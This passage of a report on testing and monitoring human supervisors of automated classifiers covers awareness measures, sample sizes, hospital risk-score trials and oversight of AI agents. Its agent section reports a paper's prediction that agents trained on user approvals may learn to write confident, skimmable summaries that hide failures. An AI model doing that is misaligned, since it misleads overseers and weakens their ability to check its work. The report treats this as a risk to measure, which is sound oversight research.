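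A comparison of two kinds of vehicle shows how hard such scores are to interpret. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 postgraduate students and research staff monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles converged on the car or drone, and participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. They used screens, a vest that vibrated on the side of the approaching vehicle, or both. When they had only the vest, the screens were off.

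| Average SART score | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone. They may have been right, because the vest pointed directly to each hazard, whereas with the screens they had to search four camera views. But for the drone, about three-fifths of the vest's advantage came from lower ratings of demand. Across both vehicles, participants did not report significantly better understanding with the vest alone than with the screens alone. Wang and colleagues collected hazard reports but do not give their accuracy, which would have shown whether the vest helped. Self-ratings cannot support their conclusion that the vest alone is enough for hazard awareness.

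Self-ratings are still worth collecting if the test also includes SAGAT questions. An officer who is confident but wrong is unlikely to ask for help, and comparing her ratings with her answers would reveal her misplaced confidence.

### Eye and body measurements

An eye tracker can show, without interrupting an officer, that she never looked at the slowing vessel, but it cannot show that she understood what she saw. People can miss a change even while looking straight at it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* covers ten studies that used both eye tracking and SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation between the two. Heart rate is even harder to interpret because it also changes with workload.

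Smith and colleagues tried to predict the answers to their freeze questions from recordings of eye movements, electrical brain activity, blood flow in the brain, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. They measured success with Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score. Their main models scored 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension and 0.26 for projection. Predicting from each signal separately and then combining the predictions raised these scores to 0.21, 0.29 and 0.34. Eye movements and electrical brain activity were the most useful signals.

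None of 50 models trained on shuffled scores did as well, so the signals seem to contain some information. But every participant's data appeared in both the training set and the test set. The models may therefore have partly learned which people tend to score well, rather than when a person is losing track. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring freezes, so scores in the two sets could overlap. Smith and colleagues say the predictions may not yet be accurate enough for real-time use.

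Detecting the moment when an officer notices a wrong label would be more useful. The brain produces a recognisable electrical signal about 80 milliseconds after a person makes a mistake. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, hoped to use such signals to study people who supervise automation. They found that researchers understood fairly well how people monitor their own errors, but knew little about how people monitor a machine's errors.

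### Return-to-manual tests

A return-to-manual test can take two forms. In one, the tester announces that the classifier has failed, removes the labels and measures how quickly and accurately the officer classifies the next 20 vessels. In the other, the tester says nothing and leaves a wrong label on the screen. The announced failure tests whether she can still classify vessels herself, and the silent failure also tests whether she notices that the classifier is wrong. A coastguard needs both tests, because an officer may cope well once she knows about a failure but take a long time to discover it.

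The average time to notice an error can mislead if it leaves out officers who never noticed. Suppose nine of ten officers using one display find the error, after an average of six minutes, while only three of ten using another find it, after an average of four. The second display has the better average but is clearly worse. The share of officers who find the error within a fixed time, such as ten minutes, is a safer measure to report.

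A return-to-manual test shows what an officer did but not why. She may have been slow because she had lost track of the traffic, was out of practice or was on the radio. SAGAT questions can help separate these causes.

### The dispute over the concept

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. John Flach warned in 1995 that the idea could become circular. For example, someone might say that the crew of the Vincennes fired on an airliner because they had lost situation awareness, and then cite the shooting as proof that they had lost it. In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further and called situation awareness a "folk model", an everyday idea that relabels a problem instead of explaining it and that no evidence could refute.

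Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure situation awareness separately from performance by comparing what a person believes with what is true, as SAGAT does. If the officer says vessel 27 is making 8 knots when it is making 3, she is wrong whether or not anything later happens to the cable. This answers the charge of circularity well, provided the tester asks before the outcome is known. It doesn't help with accident reports, because investigators usually have to infer what people knew from what they did.

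If awareness and performance are separate, it is an open question how closely they are related. Endsley concluded in her 2021 comparison that SAGAT and SPAM both predict performance. The comparison had appeared online before the journal issue, and Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues criticised its method in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020). Endsley had given a paper full marks for prediction if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant, however many were not.

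Papers easily pass that test. The typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation were 0.29, each result would have a 41% chance of being significant, and at least one of the three would be significant 79% of the time. Even if awareness and performance were unrelated, a paper with ten independent correlations would pass about 40% of the time.

Endsley also left non-significant results out of her averages because, she argued, not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is a fair point, since knowing a vessel's speed may not help an officer answer the radio. But she judged relevance by whether the result was significant, which guaranteed high averages. Her figures give an overall correlation of 0.46, while Bakdash and colleagues got 0.29 using all 241 results from 38 of her 46 papers. They say she used a similar rule when comparing how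 well the methods detect differences, so the gap between 94% and 64% is also uncertain.

Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) then carried out a full meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers. The average correlation between measured awareness and performance was 0.26, which means that awareness accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association as moderate.

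The low correlation is evidence against circularity, because two measures of the same thing should correlate much more strongly. It is a bigger problem for the common practice of using awareness as a substitute for performance. A coastguard cannot assume that officers who answer more questions correctly will also catch more wrong labels. But it can use the answers to find out why officers missed a label, for example because they knew the vessel's speed but not that it had changed.

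### How many wrong labels to insert

Suppose officers catch all 30 wrong labels in a test. They might still miss some at work. If the true miss rate is *p* and the 30 results are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so the coastguard can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 10%. In general, the limit after *n* results without a miss is

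*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*

| Wrong labels, all caught | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Comparing two displays takes more data. If officers miss 40% of wrong labels with the current display and 20% with the new one, the coastguard would need about 80 independent results from each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

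#### Repeated trials by one officer

Showing three officers ten wrong labels each gives 30 results, but they are not independent, because each officer brings the same habits and skill to every trial. Suppose one officer in ten never checks labels near the cable and the other nine always do, so the true miss rate is 10%. If the coastguard tests three officers, there is a 73% chance that all three are careful and it sees 30 perfect results. If it tests 30 officers once each, the chance of a perfect result is only 4%.

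Results from the same person can be correlated, so statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent results by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of results per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same person. If three people give ten results each and the correlation is 0.3, the 30 results are equivalent to about eight independent ones.

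Published studies often treat repeated measurements of the same person as if they came from different people. Bakdash and colleagues found this error in 10 of the 38 papers they examined. One paper analysed 54 measurements from 10 participants and reported a correlation of 0.32 with a p-value below 0.02. With one measurement per person, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.37.

#### The first failure

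The first wrong label an officer sees tests something different from the later ones. Until then, every label she has seen may have been right, as might happen in a normal week at work. Seeing a wrong one gives her a fresh reason to check. If the coastguard shows her 12 wrong labels in a session, only the first tests her while she is unsuspecting, because she has had a warning before the other 11.

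The coastguard should therefore report the first failure separately and count one result per officer, however long the session lasts. It should tell officers the classifier's real error rate, as it would at work, but not when to expect an error. Each officer can have only one first failure, so comparing two displays on this measure requires two groups. Two groups of 80 would take 160 officers, more than many coastguards could spare. Several coastguards could share a test, or one could test fewer officers and detect only a larger difference. If officers use both displays in turn, the later errors are still useful for comparing the displays, as long as the coastguard does not present them as first failures.

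### How tests mislead

Many experiments use students because they are easy to recruit. A display may help students more than officers because students have no experience to rely on, or less because they don't know what an ordinary trawler's track looks like and so cannot recognise an odd one. Researchers cannot correct student results for this difference without testing some officers.

Tests with frequent classifier errors usually overestimate how well supervisors perform, because supervisors who keep seeing wrong labels learn to check. Testers often choose a high error rate because a realistic one gives them only one or two results per session. They could get more results at a realistic rate by using more supervisors or longer sessions, but this is expensive.

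Users' preferences are also a poor guide to how well a display works. People liked the replays that slowed them down, and most of the nurses who tried the clock and bar displays preferred the equipment on which they did worse. Officers' opinions are still useful for finding practical faults, such as text too small to read at night.

Researchers can also mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of harm. If a small study finds no significant increase in workload, the true increase may still be large. Bakdash and colleagues give the example of a correlation of 0.33 among 24 people, which is not significant even though the true value could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.65. To claim that a display does no harm, researchers therefore need to set a limit in advance and collect enough data to show that any harm is below it.

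### Pass criteria

An assessor could apply the following criteria to the coastal watch. The numerical limits are examples, and each organisation should set its own according to how much damage a missed vessel could do. A label counts as missed if the officer notices it too late to protect the cable.

| What the assessor checks | The new display passes if |
|---|---|
| First wrong label near the cable, one per officer | None of 29 officers misses it, or no more than one of 46, or no more than two of 61 |
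| Comparison with the current display | Officers miss a smaller share of first wrong labels, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero |
| Correct labels | Officers wrongly overrule at most one more per 100 than with the current display |
| Understanding | Officers answer more comprehension and projection questions correctly than with the current display |
| Other duties | Radio calls take at most 10% longer |
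| Announced loss of all labels | Officers' accuracy on the next 20 vessels is at most 5 percentage points lower than with the current display |
| Self-ratings and preferences | They do not count towards passing |

For the three criteria that limit harm, the whole 95% confidence interval has to stay within the limit, not just the average.

Passing any option in the first row shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. The coastguard has to choose one before the test; otherwise it could keep adding officers until the display passed. The smallest option is the hardest to pass. If officers miss 5% of wrong labels, there is only a 23% chance that none of 29 officers will miss one, compared with about a 32% chance of passing with 46 officers.

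If officers do well on the questions but miss too many wrong labels, the display fails the test. The designer can check which questions those officers got wrong, change the display and test it again with officers who have not seen the scenarios.

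## Results from displays in working use

A display that passes its tests may still help little in daily work, where people use it for years alongside their other duties. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have shown staff a computer's risk score for some patients, hidden it for others and compared the outcomes. The job resembles the coastal watch in that software estimates which patients are getting worse and a nurse or doctor decides what to do.

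### Heart-rate scores for premature infants

Very premature infants are prone to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection whose early signs are easy to miss. In the hours or days before diagnosis, an infant's heart rate often varies less than usual, apart from brief slowdowns. An ordinary monitor hardly shows this. According to *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*, the average heart rate in one large trial rose only from 159 to 160 beats per minute near the time of diagnosis.

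That trial, reported in *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011), tested a monitor called HeRO, which converts an infant's heart-rate pattern into a score for the risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours. A score of 4 means four times the average risk. Staff saw the score on a separate screen, updated hourly, with a graph of the past five days. The researchers told them that a rising score should lead to an examination and perhaps blood tests, but required no particular action. In *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* (2022), Moorman stresses that the screen had no alarms or thresholds.

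Between 2004 and 2010, the researchers enrolled 3,003 infants with birth weights under 1,500 grams in nine intensive care units. They randomly assigned each infant to have the score displayed or only recorded, and later excluded 14 from the analysis.

| | Score displayed (1,500 infants) | Score hidden (1,489 infants) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off the ventilator, out of 120 (main outcome) | 95.9 | 93.6 | 0.08 |
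| Deaths | 122 (8.1%) | 152 (10.2%) | 0.04 |
| Deaths within 30 days of a first proven sepsis | 36 of 358 (10.0%) | 61 of 379 (16.1%) | 0.01 |
| Blood cultures per month | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.7 | 15.0 | 0.31 |

The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant. The risk of death, one of four secondary outcomes, was 22% lower with the display, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% lower to only 1% lower. In a simple comparison of the percentages of infants who died in each group, one more death in the display group would have raised the p-value above 0.05.

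Within 30 days of a first proven sepsis, 25 fewer infants died in the group with the display, close to the overall difference of 30 deaths. This makes the result more credible, because an early warning of sepsis ought to help infants with sepsis most.

However, staff knew which infants had the display and may have watched them more closely regardless of the score. Two of the researchers held shares in HeRO's maker, which also supplied the equipment and helped manage the data, although an independent statistician did the analysis.

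The display may also have led to extra tests. Infants whose scores were visible to staff had about 10% more blood cultures. Moorman later wrote that the increase was not significant, but the p-value was 0.05, which is borderline.

### Risk scores for older patients

On adult wards, the clearest positive result comes from CONCERN, a system that estimates risk from nurses' behaviour, because nurses tend to check more often on patients they are worried about. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the software analyses how often and when nurses assess each patient and gives the whole care team an hourly risk score.

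Researchers tested the CONCERN score in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, assigning whole units at random to use it or not. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units that used it and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. It adds that warning systems based on physiological measurements have had mixed results.

If nurses came to trust CONCERN's low scores and checked on those patients less often, the software would have less information about them. A coastguard would face the same risk if it ranked vessels by how often its officers had selected them.

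The University of Virginia, where HeRO's developers worked, has tried a similar approach with adults. Its display, CoMET, shows a patient's changing risk of several kinds of deterioration and updates it every 15 minutes. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, planned a randomised trial on a heart ward with 85 beds:

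- Every two months, a new random draw would decide which groups of rooms had the display. The researchers expected about 10,400 admissions over 20 months.
- If a score rose by 2 or more within three hours, the nurse was to examine the patient and consider calling a doctor or nurse practitioner. The researchers expected each nurse to see this about once every three shifts.
- The main outcome was the number of hours without an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care, during the first 21 days.

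The same staff could care for patients in both groups, so they might apply what they learned from the display to patients without it, which would make the measured benefit smaller than the real one. The trial's design is not itself evidence for or against the display. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

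Virginia's children's hospital also introduced CoMET in its 24-bed intensive care unit. *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display* compared the periods before and after the introduction, between January 2021 and June 2024. This comparison cannot show that the display changed the number of cardiac arrests, since other things may have changed in the same years.

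Some of the more impressive results come from weaker study designs. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports on 2,906 ward patients for whom software had raised an alert. Among those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone could respond, would have counted among the rest, so the comparison favours the alerts even if they have no effect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, plan a sounder test of such a predictor, in which wards start using it at different, randomly chosen times.

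### Separating the score, the display and the response

A display of this kind can save a patient only if the score rises in time, somebody notices and the treatment works. Suppose the score rises early enough for 60% of the infants who would otherwise die of sepsis, staff notice and act in half of those cases, and earlier treatment saves 30% of those infants. The system then prevents 9% of the deaths (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3). If any of the three figures were zero, it would prevent none. A trial that compares the whole system with no system measures only the combined effect, so a null result doesn't show which part failed.

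The scores that displays show can differ greatly in quality. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores using records of 362,926 patient encounters. NEWS, a simple score that staff can calculate without a computer, did better than two of the three AI scores. One of those two, the Epic Deterioration Index, typically gave one hour's warning at its high-risk level, compared with eight hours for NEWS and 11 for the best AI score. Even with a good display, one hour's warning would have left staff little time to act.

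Yet a hospital seems to have obtained good results with the Epic score. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below a cut-off because they are assumed to be otherwise alike. Among 9,938 patients, the intervention was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of an emergency-team call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. A well-organised response may have made up for a mediocre score. However, the number of emergency calls depends on how staff prefer to ask for help as well as on how ill the patients are.

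None of these studies isolates the effect of showing a trend. In the infant trial, staff with the display saw a new score's current value and five-day graph, while the other staff saw neither. To isolate the graph's effect, researchers would need a group that saw the current score without the graph.

Such a trial would have to be very large. If the graph accounts for half of the difference in deaths, so that 8.1% of infants die with the graph and 9.15% with the number alone, the trial would need about 22,000 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* reports that just over 50,000 infants are born at this weight in the United States each year.

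Measuring how soon staff examine an infant after the score rises would be more practical, because every rise would provide a data point. Moorman writes that clinicians often act on the trend more than on the size of the risk. If so, staff who see the graph should examine infants sooner, though that would not prove that the graph saves lives.

The hospital trends also differ from the speed graph that the coastal watch officer needs. HeRO's five-day graph plots the computer's estimate, much as a graph of the classifier's score for "fishing" would. The infant trial is therefore better evidence for plotting a good score than for plotting a vessel's speed, although HeRO's screen also showed 30 minutes of the heart rate itself.

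### People overseeing AI agents

There is much less evidence on people who supervise AI agents. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps, such as finding a fault in software, changing the code and running it.

A recent field study concerns a simpler system, a chat assistant that 159 students used for exercises in a university statistics course in Germany. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed the course's eight tutors for three months. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymous conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers sat in on 12 weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

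At the first workshop, after six weeks, tutors called the work boring and repetitive, and most did not know whether their comments had any effect. The researchers made six changes in the ninth week:

| Change | What followed |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Seven tutors valued the control |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Tutors described a sense of community |
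| Replies to the tutors' comments | Tutors valued these but wanted them more often |
| A button for saving conversations for later | Tutors said little about it, though one used it to prepare discussions with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some tutors used them to correct particular errors, but students could not reply |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' comments | Tutors saw more purpose in the work but remained unsure whether their comments mattered |

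In the questionnaires, seven tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. However, seven also rated the work as no more connected with other people than before, or less, although they had praised the sharing page in the workshop.

The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, with no comparison group. The researchers also studied how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. A more enjoyable task may keep people attentive for longer, but this study did not test that.

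The tutors were also unsure what counted as an error, and one had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation but not in another. No display can settle this until somebody decides how the assistant should behave. Similarly, before a coastguard can count anyone's mistakes, it has to decide whether "fishing" includes a trawler waiting to lower its net.

#### Do agents make their users passive?

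*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes a broader claim, that current agent products make people worse at supervising them. The argument goes as follows:

1. An agent asks its user to approve one action after another, and produces more text than the user can read.
2. The user stops reading closely and relies on shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's stated plan.
3. With less practice, the user loses the skills needed to judge the work.
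4. If developers train the agent on users' approvals, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that get approved, which weakens supervision further.

The first two steps have some direct support. Some experienced developers have said that they treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and that they assume code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Others have said they find it hard to stay engaged. These are self-reports, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is or how many errors it causes.

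The evidence for the third step comes mostly from other kinds of work. The paper cites research on older automation and a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It calls the essay study "initial evidence", and writing an essay is quite different from checking an agent's actions. The fourth step is a prediction, which the paper calls a potential feedback loop.

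The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan while it runs. That is reasonable, but only measurements of the same users over months or years could show which side is right, and the paper reports none of its own.

#### Agents and classifiers

Supervising an agent, like supervising a classifier, requires staying alert through long runs of acceptable output to catch the occasional error. In both jobs, people who have to approve too many proposals can start approving them out of habit. Findings about vigilance and trust in classifiers may therefore also apply to agents.

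A patrol boat can check whether a vessel is fishing, and the answer is yes or no. Checking an agent's changes to a program is different, because dozens of changes may be acceptable and a mistake may lie in one step out of hundreds. The agent may also have deleted a file before anyone reads about it.

An officer who doubts a label can check the vessel's speed, which does not come from the classifier. An agent's user often depends on the agent's own summary, which can omit failures. This summary corresponds to the label, and the raw log of commands and changed files corresponds to the vessel's track. It makes sense to show both, as on a vessel display, but a long log takes far more time to read than a speed graph. A display that helps with vessels may therefore not help equally with agents.

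### Monitoring a display after introduction

Tests done before a display goes into use show how officers perform over a few sessions. To find out whether that performance lasts, a coastguard can log overrides and missed errors, check a sample of the labels that nobody questioned, retest the classifier after each update and watch for approvals that are too fast. None of the hospital or agent studies described above tested whether these measures improve supervision, though each measure has some indirect support from research or statistics.

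#### Overrides and missed errors

The log should record each label and its confidence, the version of the classifier, what the officer did and when, and her reason for any override. If a later track or patrol report shows what the vessel was really doing, somebody should add that to the log.

The number of overrides means little without this later information. In this invented example, correct overrides fall by half between January and June for two very different reasons:

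| | January | June, if the classifier improved | June, if officers became less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Correct overrides | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Missed errors | 2 | 1 | 6 |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends tracking whether people disagree with the automation less over time or as cases become more complex. It cites research on clinicians who receive repeated alerts, but does not test this tracking. EU law will require supervisors of high-risk systems to be able to override an output, and a log shows whether they ever use that ability.

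The log should also include radio calls and other interventions. Otherwise, if an officer calls a suspicious vessel and it turns away from the cable, a later reviewer could mistake a useful warning for a false alarm because no damage followed.

#### Labels that nobody questioned

An override log contains only the errors that somebody noticed. To estimate the rest, the coastguard can draw a random sample of labels that nobody questioned and find out what those vessels were doing. The reviewer should examine the track before seeing the label, so that the label does not influence the judgement.

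It makes sense to sample more heavily near cables, but the estimate then has to allow for that. Suppose the reviewer checks 100 labels from each area:

| Place | Unquestioned labels | Wrong in the sample of 100 | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a cable | 600 | 3 | 18 |
| Open water | 9,400 | 1 | 94 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4 of 200 | 112 |

The correct estimate of the error rate is about 1.1%, rather than the 2% found by dividing 4 by 200, because most vessels are in open water. The support for this measure is statistical. With so few errors, the estimates are rough, so the coastguard should combine several months of data before drawing conclusions.

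#### Updates to the classifier

A new version of the classifier can be as accurate as the old one and still make different mistakes. Suppose each version mislabels 10 of the same 1,000 recorded vessels, but only four vessels are in both sets of 10. The new version then gets six vessels wrong that the old one labelled correctly. Officers who have learned where the old version fails will not expect those errors.

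Before each update, the coastguard should run both versions on the same recorded tracks and examine every label that differs, starting with vessels near cables. It can then run the new version on live traffic for a few weeks without showing officers its labels. Hidden labels cannot influence what officers do, so their accuracy is easier to judge. The infant trial similarly recorded scores but hid them from staff for half of its patients.

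The comparison of hospital scores found large differences between programs meant for the same job, which gives some support for rechecking. But it compared separate products, so it does not show how much one product changes between versions. If an update alters the display or the way officers use it, the coastguard should also repeat the tests with officers.

#### Approvals too fast to involve reading

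The evidence table for the slowing vessel takes about 25 seconds to read. An officer who opens it and approves the label three seconds later cannot have read the whole table. That may be harmless for a familiar trawler in open water, so the coastguard should compare approval times for similar cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* names two warning signs: review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and review times that do not rise for more complex work.

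Approval times are weak evidence by themselves. An officer may approve quickly because she recognises the situation, or slowly because she was on the telephone. If managers set a minimum time, officers can wait before clicking. The paper also warns that timing officers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. A coastguard can reduce that risk by reporting times for whole shifts instead of individuals.

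Planting known errors is a more direct check, which the paper also recommends. If an officer sees 200 labels a shift and 1% are wrong, she meets about ten real errors in five shifts. Adding one planted error every five shifts would hardly change what she expects. At that rate, 20 officers who each work 20 shifts a month would together receive about 80 planted errors a month, enough to estimate roughly how often the group misses one.

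The planted cases should come from recorded tracks, so that no real vessel carries a false label. The software should show that a case was planted as soon as the officer responds, or after a few minutes if she does not, and before she sends a patrol boat to look for the vessel.
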